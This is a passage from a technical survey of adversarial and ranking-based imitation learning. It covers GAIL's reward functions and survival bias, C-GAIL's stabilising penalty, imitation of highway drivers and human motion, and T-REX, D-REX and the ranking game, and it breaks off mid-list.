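R3GAN's recipe has been less successful outside image generation. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (He, 2026) adapted it to fill gaps in series of weather, electricity and air-quality measurements. The imitator received a rough first estimate of the missing values and learned to correct it. When the estimate was zero or the average, the error fell by 48 to 70 percent. When it came from linear interpolation, which draws a straight line across each gap, the error grew by an average of 0.7 percent over eight runs, with results ranging from 3.0 percent worse to 1.1 percent better. The average excludes a ninth run, which was 21.9 percent worse, because its log showed a fault.

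The runs can't show whether comparison helped or hurt, because they differed in several settings and none removed the discriminator or replaced the paired loss with an absolute one. They do show that stable training was not enough to make the method useful for this task. He hypothesizes that the discriminator judges whether a whole series looks plausible, and provides little information about the value at a particular moment once the series looks right. Measuring success by average absolute error also puts imitation at a disadvantage. Even a perfect imitator, which filled each gap with a random draw from the plausible values, would have a larger average error than a method that always chose their median.

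## Absolute classifiers in control: GAIL, human demonstrators and human drivers

An image generator produces each sample in one step, but a robot or simulated driver takes hundreds of actions, each of which affects the situations that follow. The imitator therefore receives a reward from the discriminator at every step and learns to maximize the total over an episode. Because the rewards add up, their overall level matters as well as the differences between them. An absolute discriminator determines this level, but a pairwise loss does not.

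### What GAIL compares

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), compares how often the imitator and the demonstrator take each action in each situation. Write x for a situation together with an action, and x_t for the pair at step t. The occupancy measure of a behavior is

N(x) = E[Σ_t γ^t · 1(x_t = x)],

where 1(x_t = x) equals 1 if the pair x occurs at step t and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

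Only one policy produces a given occupancy measure N, so an imitator that matches the demonstrator's measure also matches the demonstrator's behavior. If each step earns a reward r(x), the expected total is Σ_x N(x) r(x), so rewards for single steps can correct whole episodes. For example, a simulated driver may copy every steering movement almost exactly and still drift slowly toward the edge of the road. A discriminator can detect this drift from single steps, because the demonstrator was never so close to the edge.

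Ho and Ermon started from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function that explains the demonstrator's choices and then trains an imitator to minimize that cost. They proved that the two stages together amount to bringing the imitator's occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's. The measure of closeness depends on the penalty applied to the cost function, and they found a penalty that yields the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They could then train a discriminator alongside the imitator instead of running a computationally intensive search for a cost function.

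GAIL updates the imitator with TRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change the action probabilities. Without that limit, a few noisy episodes could make the imitator much worse. The objective can also include an entropy bonus, which rewards choosing actions more randomly.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not people. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while supervised copying never exceeded 60 percent of the demonstrator's performance. On a simple reaching task, supervised copying needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

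GAIL's main drawback was the amount of practice it required. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noted that about 200 recorded steps of demonstration could be enough for many tasks, but that the imitator might need 25 million steps of its own. They reduced this practice by a factor of about ten by storing and reusing old experience. Their discriminator therefore compares demonstrations with a mixture of past imitators instead of only the current one. In theory this calls for a correction, but the method worked well without it.

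### From a probability to a reward

Let D(x) again be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that step x comes from a demonstration. Three rewards are common: −log(1 − D), which is how GAIL's reward is usually written; log D; and their sum, the logit log(D/(1 − D)).

| D(x) | −log(1 − D) | log D | Sum (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | −2.303 | −2.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
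| 0.9 | 2.303 | −0.105 | 2.197 |

All three rewards rank steps in the same order but give them different values. Each additional step increases the total under the first reward, which is always positive, and reduces it under the second, which is always negative, even when the imitator matches the demonstrator perfectly and D is one half everywhere. Many simulated tasks end an episode when the robot falls over or reaches its goal, and the usual implementation gives no reward after that. An imitator can then gain reward by changing the length of the episode instead of behaving more like the demonstrator.

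Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated the problem with a task that has a start, a middle point and a goal. The demonstrator goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. An imitator could instead return from the middle to the start once before going to the goal, taking four steps in all.

The step from the start to the middle makes up half of the steps on either route, so the best discriminator gives it a probability of one half. The final step makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the imitator's, so it gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations and gets 0. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the three kinds of step earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. If γ is 0.99, the demonstrator's route earns a total of 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more because the imitator collects the reward for the first step twice, even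 though the discriminator identifies the step back with certainty.

The reward log D has the opposite problem, because it is always negative and a robot that is supposed to stay upright can reduce its total penalty by falling over immediately. The logit, used as a reward, can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the imitator's steps, so most logits are negative and the imitator may learn to end its episodes early.

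A survival bonus can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so the robot received a reward of 0.693 at every step and no information about the demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score, more than supervised copying achieved. Good results on tasks that reward staying upright are therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything.

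They fix this by continuing every finished episode in an imaginary end state, for which the discriminator also learns a reward. If demonstrators finish quickly, being in the end state looks like a demonstration and earns a high reward. If the imitator falls over where demonstrators don't, the discriminator can penalize its early arrival in the end state.

They tested this with human demonstrators, who wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a simulated robot arm. Their task was either to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible or to push one block next to another. With −log(1 − D) and no end-state reward, the imitator failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. With the learned end-state reward, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

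### A reward function found by automated search

The choice of reward function can also affect how useful the training signal is. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for a better function. They started with the three rewards above and a fourth that corresponds to KL(p‖q). A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combined pairs of these functions into new ones, written as code. The researchers trained an imitator with each candidate, measured the Wasserstein distance between its behavior and the demonstrations, and kept the best candidates for the next round.

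After 200 candidates and three hours on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, the best function was

r(z) = ½ σ(z) · (tanh(z) + 1),

where z is the discriminator's logit. Since ½(tanh(z) + 1) equals σ(2z), this is simply σ(z) · σ(2z), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. On the game used for the search, it reduced the distance to the demonstrations by 20 percent and raised the normalized score by 12.5 percent compared with −log(1 − D), the best of the starting functions.

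Chirra and colleagues attribute the gain to how the function rewards poor steps. During training, most logits fell between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that they associated with nearly random behavior. At a logit of −2, −log(1 − D) still gives a reward of 0.127, which is 18 percent of its value at 0. The new function gives 0.002, less than 1 percent of its value at 0. Bad and very bad steps therefore receive nearly the same reward, while the slope stays useful for moderately good ones.

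The function also did well on two other simplified video games and on simulated robots. On the robots, it had a higher average than the alternatives but a slightly lower median than the logit. Its advantage depended on how they regularized the discriminator. With a gradient penalty, it scored 0.85 across three games, where 1 is the demonstrator's score, and −log(1 − D) scored 0.73. Without regularization, it scored 0.80 and −log(1 − D) scored 0.85.

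Because the new reward is never negative, it still includes a survival bonus, which is 0.25 per step after a perfect match. Every robot episode had 1,000 steps, so the bonus could not affect the choice between behaviors. Game episodes varied in length, and Chirra and colleagues found that fixing the length made performance much worse. They suspected that the logit did poorly on the games because its mostly negative rewards led the imitator to end episodes early. The new function's advantage on the games may likewise come partly from never being negative. The demonstrators in all these experiments were again trained programs.

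### What an unknown constant does to a long episode

A pairwise discriminator adds to this problem. Its best score is s(x) = log(p(x)/q(x)) + c, where p and q are now the shares of steps that the demonstrator and the imitator spend on x, and the comparisons do not determine c. Suppose the score serves directly as the reward. Without discounting, an episode of T steps then earns

Σ_t s(x_t) = Σ_t log(p(x_t)/q(x_t)) + cT.

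An offset of 0.1 per step adds 1 to the return of a 10-step episode and 100 to the return of a 1,000-step episode. The made-up returns below show how such a small offset can reverse what the imitator learns.

| Episode | Steps | Correct return | With c = 0.1 | With c = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a block promptly | 10 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Wanders near the block | 1,000 | −50 | 50 | −150 |
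| Stays upright | 1,000 | 20 | 120 | −80 |
| Falls over at once | 10 | −5 | −4 | −6 |

A positive offset rewards the imitator for wandering instead of reaching the block, and a negative one rewards it for falling over. Discounting reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If γ is 0.99, the offset contributes 9.6c to the short episode and 100c to the long one. The pairwise loss doesn't constrain c, so c can also drift during training.

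If the discriminator only compares actions taken in the same situation, the offset can differ between situations, as it can between prompts for a language model. But unlike a language model's answer, which doesn't change the prompt, a robot's action changes its next situation, so the robot could learn to seek out situations whose offset happens to be high. Drawing pairs from all situations together leaves only one constant offset to fix.

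There are several ways to deal with this constant:

- **Equal lengths.** If every episode has the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to each return. This works only if the reward is the score itself. A curved function such as −log(1 − D) gives different relative rewards when the scores shift.
- **An end state.** Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy also works here if the same discriminator scores the end state. Every episode then continues forever, and the offset adds c/(1 − γ) to each return, however early the task ended.
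- **Normalization.** The probabilities p(x) must add up to 1, so the average of e^s(x) over the imitator's own steps equals e^c. Taking the logarithm of that average gives c.
- **An absolute loss.** Adding a little ordinary cross-entropy to the pairwise loss anchors the scores, because cross-entropy is lowest when the offset is zero.

The third method recovers the right values in the earlier two-option example, where the proportions were (0.8, 0.2) in the demonstrations and (0.5, 0.5) for the imitator. Suppose the pairwise scores are 100 and 98.614. The logarithm of the average of e^100 and e^98.614 is 99.530. Subtracting this from each score gives 0.470 and −0.916, the logits of the best absolute discriminator. With real data, a few very high scores can dominate the average, so the estimate may be noisy.

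Jolicoeur-Martineau's averaged discriminator is a simpler correction that compares each score with the average score of the opposite kind. In this example the demonstrations average 99.723, which would give the imitator's steps rewards of 0.277 and −1.109. This removes the unknown constant but makes both rewards too low by 0.193, which is KL(p‖q). Over 1,000 steps, the bias adds up to −193. It disappears only as the imitator comes close to matching the demonstrations, so it could still encourage short episodes early in training.

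### Why GAIL's training oscillates

Even with a suitable reward, GAIL's performance can rise and fall sharply during training. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) analyzed this with control theory, which studies how to bring a changing system to a desired state and keep it there. They wrote equations for how the discriminator's outputs and the imitator's action probabilities change during training. In the desired state, the imitator matches the demonstrator and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

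Luo and colleagues proved that GAIL with an entropy bonus doesn't stay in the desired state, where the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. In that state, the discriminator's reward no longer favors any action, but the bonus still favors randomness. An imitator that had learned to choose one of two actions 80 percent of the time would therefore start to move toward 50 percent. Removing the bonus would let GAIL stay in the desired state, but they wanted to keep it because it encourages exploration.

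The entropy bonus explains why GAIL may settle in the wrong place, but it doesn't explain all of GAIL's oscillation. Ho and Ermon used the bonus on only one of their nine tasks. The two-parameter example by Huang and colleagues has no entropy bonus, yet its parameters circle the solution forever without reaching it.

Luo and colleagues therefore designed a controller with two correction terms, which pull the imitator and the discriminator toward the desired state. They proved that training then converges from nearby starting points in a simplified setting with one-step episodes. The imitator's term requires the demonstrator's exact action probabilities, which are unknown in practice. C-GAIL, their practical method, therefore keeps only the discriminator's term, a penalty of (k/2)(D(x) − ½)². The proof doesn't cover C-GAIL, so the case for it depends on experiments.

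The table gives the average return and its standard deviation on five simulated bodies. The demonstrators were trained programs.

| Body | Demonstrator | GAIL | C-GAIL | Supervised copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,408 ± 110 | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 | 1,937 ± 227 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,465 ± 162 | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 | 3,465 ± 151 |
| Hopper | 2,631 ± 19 | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 | 2,830 ± 265 |
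| Swimmer | 298 ± 1 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 | 298 ± 1 |
| Walker | 2,631 ± 112 | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 | 2,672 ± 95 |

The average improved most on the ant, but the spread became much smaller on all five. Luo and colleagues also added the penalty to Kostrikov and colleagues' method, using four demonstrations and five random seeds. With the penalty, training converged five times faster on the hopper and twice as fast on the half-cheetah. The range of oscillation shrank by a factor of about ten on the ant and more than three on the walker. By the end of training, the penalty had more than halved the Wasserstein distance between the situations the imitator visited and those the demonstrator visited on all five bodies tested.

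So a small change to an absolute discriminator can remove much of the instability that a pairwise loss is meant to fix. A fair test of pairwise losses in control would have to compare them with an absolute discriminator that uses this kind of regularization.

### How human demonstrations change the results

The largest comparison of methods is still the 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 imitators on ten tasks. They varied dozens of settings at once and estimated how well each option performed when the other settings suited it. This avoids a common problem with smaller studies, where an option may look bad only because the researchers tuned everything else for the alternative.

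Orsini and colleagues' results confirm that survival bias can determine which reward function does best in a comparison. Five of the tasks had episodes of varying length, and longer episodes generally meant better performance. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives, but adding a learned end-state reward removed that advantage. The researchers concluded that much of the apparent learning had come from the sign of the reward.

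They also compared two kinds of demonstrator on the same tasks. A simulated hand with five fingers had to open a door or hammer in a nail, and the demonstrations came either from a trained program or from a person controlling the hand. Several conclusions changed with the source:

| Choice | Program as demonstrator | Person as demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | Logit | −log(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's input | Situations and actions | Situations only |
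| Discriminator's size | Less important | Smaller networks clearly better |
| Regularization | Helpful on harder tasks | More important |
| Best regularizer | Spectral normalization | PUGAIL |

PUGAIL changes the discriminator's loss to allow for the possibility that some of the imitator's steps are already as good as the demonstrator's.

Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. A person may pause to think before acting, so in the same situation they mostly stay still and occasionally make the important movement. A person's next action may also depend on things that the current situation doesn't show. People could end a recording when they thought the task was complete, while the imitator had to act for exactly 200 steps. Some recordings were longer than that, and some of the hammering attempts had probably failed.

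The imitator therefore may have been unable to match the human demonstrations exactly, which could explain why the best reward changed. The logit reward corresponds to KL(q‖p), which can become infinite, while −log(1 − D) corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit helps when some mismatch is unavoidable. Survival bias is an unlikely explanation, because all the imitator's episodes had the same length.

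The mismatch in timing may also explain why hiding the actions from the discriminator helped. To fit its movement into 200 steps, the imitator might have had to pass through similar positions at a different speed, which requires different actions. A discriminator given the actions could have penalized the imitator for that difference.

Two tasks are too few to establish how to imitate people in general, but they show that a ranking of methods based on artificial demonstrators may not hold for human ones. The experiments by Ho and Ermon, Luo and colleagues, and Chirra and colleagues all used artificial demonstrators, so their results are weak evidence of which method would imitate people most faithfully.

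### Imitating highway drivers

Traffic recordings provide many more human demonstrations. Developers of automated cars want to test them among simulated drivers that drive like people. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GAIL on recordings of highway traffic in California. The imitator took as input information about its own car and the surrounding traffic, and output an acceleration and a rate of turning. The researchers used a recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier moments.

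Driving has no natural score, so the researchers measured realism in several ways. They compared the simulated car's position with the real car's at the same moment, as well as the distributions of speed, acceleration, turn rate and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). They also tracked lane changes, collisions, hard braking and time spent off the road. Overall, GAIL outperformed rule-based drivers and models trained by supervised imitation on these measures, and it reproduced the human rate of lane changes.

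These measures can disagree even for a very good imitator. A driver in a given position might reasonably change lanes or stay. An imitator that makes each choice as often as people do will often end up far from the recorded car, while one that always takes a path between the two could have a smaller error but look less human.

A low collision rate doesn't show on its own that the imitator has learned human caution. Recorded traffic contains almost no collisions, so an ideal discriminator gives a collision a probability close to 0 of being human. The logit reward then imposes a very large penalty, whereas −log(1 − D) only withholds the reward for that step. If the simulator ends an episode at a crash, −log(1 − D) still discourages crashing, because the imitator loses all the rewards it would have collected later. But this incentive exists even if the discriminator has learned nothing about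 driving.

Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, found that simulated drivers trained one at a time did not generalize well when they controlled many cars together. Each car met traffic that differed from the recordings, because its neighbors were imperfect imitators too. Training many copies together made the drivers more stable. In 2019 the same group added explicit penalties for undesirable events such as collisions. The imitator can learn from these penalties which mistakes matter most, which it can't learn from the density ratio alone.

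More recent simulators mostly use other methods. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, models generate 32 possible eight-second continuations of a traffic scene. The evaluation estimates how probable the real continuation was under the simulated ones, using measures of motion, interactions between road users and position on the road. Strong entries have treated small movements like words and predicted the next one, as a language model does.

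*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a model can deal with compounding errors without a discriminator. During training, the model moves the cars itself, choosing whichever of its most probable movements stays closest to the recording. It then learns, through supervised learning, to continue from the slightly wrong positions it has reached. A model with 7 million parameters trained this way outperformed one with 102 million and ranked first in the challenge when submitted.

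### Human movement on a robot's body

Drivers and their imitators control similar cars, but a humanoid robot has to imitate people whose weight, strength and joints differ from its own. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) applied GAIL's approach to recorded human movement. The simulated body had 56 joint angles and was based on one of the recorded people, but its physical properties probably resembled that person's only to a limited extent, and some of the recordings came from other people.

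*AMP* (2021) extended the approach to large collections of varied movements. Its discriminator scores how much short pieces of the robot's movement look like those in the collection. This score serves as a reward, which can be combined with a reward for completing a task. Nobody has to specify which recorded pose the robot should match at each moment.

The difference between human and robot bodies can make such a discriminator useless as a guide. Before training, developers usually transfer the human poses to the robot's joints without simulating forces. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDM* that the resulting motions may include feet that slide or sink into the ground, or movements that the motors can't produce. The discriminator can then recognize demonstrations by these errors instead of by the style of movement. It separates the demonstrations from the robot's own movements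 early in training, and its reward stops helping the robot improve.

Pairwise judgment wouldn't solve this on its own. If every demonstration contains an error that the robot can't reproduce, comparing a demonstration with the robot's movement is just as easy as judging either alone, and the ideal absolute and pairwise losses both fall to zero.

PDM instead changes what the robot imitates. One simulated robot learns to follow the human recordings as closely as its body allows. A second learns to perform a task while moving like the first. The discriminator compares the two robots, and its logit provides a reward for both, with the sign reversed for one of them. Since both have the same body, every demonstration is physically possible. In simulation, the discriminator's scores for the two robots converged without the early separation. Zhang and colleagues then used the second controller on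 a real robot, which kept the desired style while walking, climbed obstacles and performed a flip on command. However, because the second robot imitates the first rather than the human recordings, its demonstrations lack anything the first robot fails to reproduce.

### The missing test of comparison in control

The closest thing to a comparison in this area is *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025), in which the discriminator receives the difference between a recorded pose and the simulated character's pose at the same moment. The difference covers the position, rotation and speed of the body and its joints. The only positive example is a vector of zeros, which represents a perfect copy, and all the character's actual differences are negative examples.

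An ideal discriminator would provide no guidance here, because it would assign a probability of 0 to any nonzero difference, whether the character was a millimeter or a meter away. A gradient penalty prevents this by making the score change gradually, so smaller errors get higher scores. The discriminator also learns which combinations of errors the character still has trouble reducing, which replaces the manual weighting of errors in ordinary motion tracking. Zhang and colleagues reported that a simulated humanoid and a simulated robot trained this way moved about as well as those trained with the best tracking methods.

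This discriminator uses both samples, but it is trained with ordinary cross-entropy and isn't pairwise in the sense of choosing which sample is the demonstration. Its goal is also different, because the character has to reproduce one recording moment by moment. A character that walked differently each time would count as making errors, even if its variation matched that of real people.

No published experiment in control seems to have replaced an absolute loss with a relativistic one and left the rest of the method unchanged. Such an experiment would need to use the logit as the reward in both versions, the same gradient penalties, and either equal episode lengths or a learned end-state reward. Otherwise, a difference in results might come from the unknown constant. It would also need human demonstrators, since Orsini and colleagues' results suggest that trained programs are a poor substitute.

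## Learning from ranked demonstrations: T-REX, D-REX and the ranking game

In control, researchers have used pairwise losses mostly to compare the quality of behavior. Someone judges which of two recordings shows better behavior, and a model learns a reward that matches these judgments. These methods are a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind observed behavior.

### Many rewards explain the same behavior

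Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, or nearly so. Write N_E(x) for the demonstrator's occupancy measure and N(x) for that of any other policy. A reward r explains the demonstrations if

Σ_x r(x) N_E(x) ≥ Σ_x r(x) N(x) for every achievable N.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study the feasible reward set, which is the set of rewards that pass this test. The set always includes useless rewards, such as one that is zero everywhere. Under that reward all behavior earns the same, so the demonstrator's behavior is optimal. Each method therefore needs a further assumption to choose among the rewards in the set.

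Kim and colleagues note that likelihood-based methods tend to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it isn't optimal. This suits faithful imitation but not learning to do the task well.

Ranking methods address both problems by using labels that record which of two samples is better, rather than which came from the demonstrator. Both samples may come from the same demonstrator. Pairwise discriminators and ranking models use the same Bradley-Terry formula, but their scores mean different things. In a discriminator, a gap of log 4 between A and B means that A's density ratio is four times B's, while in a ranking model it means that judges prefer A four times as often as B, even if no one ever does A.

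### How T-REX learns a reward

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. T-REX uses the situations in that record and doesn't need the actions.

1. Someone ranks the trajectories from worst to best.
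2. The algorithm picks two trajectories of different rank and cuts a short snippet from each. The snippet from the better trajectory counts as the better one.
3. A neural network assigns a reward r(s) to every situation s. The sum over a snippet is its score, R. If snippet j should beat snippet i, the loss is −log σ(R(j) − R(i)).
4. The network's parameters are then frozen, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains an imitator to earn as much of the learned reward as possible.

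Twelve trajectories give only 66 pairs but thousands of pairs of snippets. Some of the labels will be wrong because a poor trajectory can contain a good snippet.

Suppose a robot covers 1 meter in the lower-ranked snippets and 2 meters in the higher-ranked ones, and the network learns only w, the reward per meter. The scores then differ by w, so any positive w ranks the snippets correctly. If every label is correct, the loss keeps falling as w grows, and the ranking determines only the sign of w. If a quarter of the labels are reversed, the loss is lowest at w = log 3, or about 1.10. In both cases the imitator gets the most reward by running as fast as its body allows, perhaps 10 meters per snippet, which is much faster than any demonstration.

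For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets. They trained five networks on different pairs, divided each network's output by its standard deviation, and used the average as the reward. They added the simulator's standard penalty for large joint forces. Robots trained on the penalty alone did not move forward, so the learned reward was necessary for forward movement.

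### What one ranking can rule out

A single strict ranking rules out the all-zero reward. Under that reward both snippets score 0, so the loss is log 2. Any reward that gives the better snippet an even slightly higher total has a lower loss. For snippets of equal length, the same argument rules out every constant reward.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, calculated how quickly additional rankings narrow the set of possible reward functions. They treated the reward as a weighted sum of features, so each ranking cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. If the cuts are random, log₂(1/(1 − f)) of them are enough to remove a fraction f of the possibilities, so seven are enough to remove 99 percent.

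Rankings of real demonstrations don't cut down the set of possible reward functions at random. If the better attempts always involve a large red box and the worse ones a small blue box, each comparison is equally consistent with a reward for size and a reward for color, and more comparisons of the same kind don't help distinguish the two.

Comparing snippets of equal length also leaves the reward's constant offset undetermined, as with a pairwise discriminator. For video games, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a sigmoid before training the imitator. Every step then earned a reward between 0 and 1, so the imitator received a survival bonus of unknown size.

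### Results against the best demonstration and GAIL

The robots' task was to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The demonstrations came from programs at early points in their training, and the true reward determined the ranking. Later stages in the table include better demonstrations. The values are average distances traveled.

| Body and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | Trained on true reward |
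|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| Half-cheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| Half-cheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. The exception was the second ant stage, where the learned reward correlated less well with the true one and T-REX covered about an eighth of the distance of the best demonstration. GAIL also beat the best demonstration at every hopper stage, possibly because of a survival bonus.

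The comparison with GAIL isn't even-handed, because GAIL received all the demonstrations, including the worst, with no indication of which were better. GAIL is designed to imitate the demonstrations it receives, so its low scores partly result from imitating poor ones.

On eight Atari video games, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations by partly trained programs, with the score and the number of lives hidden. GAIL received 10 demonstrations from the program that had produced the best of those 12.

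| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

In the best of three training runs, T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score on four. Earlier work had found that adversarial methods fail on Atari even with nearly optimal demonstrations, so GAIL was a weak baseline here. On Pong, T-REX's reward favored long games without a clear winner, as a survival bonus would.

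Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores. T-REX scored 6,869 on Q*bert, where the best human scored 875, and 20,000 on Video Pinball, where the best human scored 4,210. It also beat the best human on Space Invaders. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human scored 2,600, and did worse than the best human on Ms. Pac-Man. Both games require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several goals.

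Human rankings were less reliable than true scores. Paid online workers watched pairs of the programs' demonstrations, and the majority judgment was right for 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games. It scored almost nothing on Enduro, where the judgments were least accurate.

### D-REX: noise in place of a judge

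Ranking demonstrations takes work, and old recordings may come without any ranking. Disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), which Brown and colleagues introduced later in 2019, generates the ranking automatically. It first trains a policy on the demonstrations by behavioral cloning. It then runs this policy at increasing noise levels ε, where ε is the probability of replacing an action with a random one. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. D-REX used 20 noise levels with five runs each for the robots, and five levels with 20 runs each for Atari.

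The method assumes that the clone is clearly better than random behavior and that more noise makes it worse. Features that become more common as noise increases receive a low reward, and features that are equally common at every noise level receive little weight.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. On the half-cheetah, D-REX earned a return of 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration and 85 for GAIL. GAIL did better on the hopper, with 2,700 against D-REX's 2,072. On every game except Pong, D-REX also did better than programs trained with a reward of just +1 for each step they survived, so the reward it learned usually contained more than a survival bonus.

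D-REX labels each pair of runs by which one came from the less noisy policy, much as a discriminator's labels record where a sample came from. The labels contain no direct information about quality, so the optimum for pairwise discriminators applies. With two noise levels and a score that can depend on the whole trajectory, including its actions, the best score is the logarithm of how much more probable the trajectory is under low noise than under high noise. That score is highest when every action is the clone's most probable one, so an ideal classifier would reward copying the clone. D-REX can outperform the demonstrator because its network scores single situations and has to generalize. If less noisy runs are faster, the network may give even higher scores to runs faster than any it was trained on.

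The noise levels also contain information that D-REX discards. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) considers three trajectories with scores R₁, R₂ and R₃, ordered from least to most noise. For fixed R₁ and R₃, the loss is lowest when R₂ is halfway between them. Noise levels of 0, 50 and 100 percent therefore give the same scores as levels of 0, 1 and 100 percent, although 1 percent noise hardly changes the behavior.

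Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls as noise increases and found S-shaped curves that differed between tasks. Their method, SSRR, estimates the curve using a reward learned by an adversarial discriminator in place of the true reward, then fits a final reward to the curve. The resulting policies improved on the demonstrations by 141 to 192 percent on three simulated robots, compared with 39 to 89 percent for D-REX. On a real robot, SSRR learned a table-tennis stroke that returned the ball 32 percent faster than the human demonstrations, with 40 percent more topspin.

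The exact curve may matter less than these results suggest. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) cites a later analysis of SSRR that attributed most of the extrapolation to the rule that more noise means worse performance. But *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that performance may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks, and that a fixed reward can mislead an imitator in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

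### The ranking game

In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) combine adversarial imitation and learning from rankings in one framework, a game with two players. The reward player looks for a reward that agrees with rankings of behaviors, and the policy player (the imitator) maximizes that reward. The ranking of the expert's behavior above the imitator's is always available.

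GAIL is the special case in which the list contains only this ranking. Minimizing its loss widens the expert's lead in average reward as far as a penalty on the reward allows, and the two players take turns making small updates. In T-REX, the list contains only fixed rankings of recorded trajectories, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the reward player moves only once, before the imitator starts training.

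Sikchi and colleagues proposed a loss that can use both kinds of ranking. For each ranked pair of behaviors it is

L_k = E_lower[R(x)²] + E_higher[(R(x) − k)²],

where x is a step, E averages over the steps of one behavior, and k is the target gap. The loss pulls rewards toward 0 for the worse behavior and toward k for the better one.

A short calculation relates this to discriminators. Let p be the expert's distribution over steps and q the imitator's. If "expert above imitator" is the only ranking, a particular x contributes q(x)R(x)² + p(x)(R(x) − k)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

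R*(x) = k · p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)),

which is k times the output of the best absolute discriminator. The ranking is between two behaviors, but the loss judges one step at a time. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it leaves no unknown constant. Its best reward is never negative, however, so it still includes a survival bonus.

The order in which the players move matters. In the earlier two-option example, with k = 1, the first rewards are 0.62 for A and 0.29 for B. An imitator that fully maximized this reward would always choose A, more often than the 80 percent in the demonstrations. The next rewards would be 0.44 for A and 1 for B, so the imitator would switch to always choosing B.

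Sikchi and colleagues therefore treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves while anticipating the follower's best response. They tried both assignments:

- **Policy as leader.** The reward trains almost to convergence on the imitator's current behavior, and the imitator then takes only a few steps.
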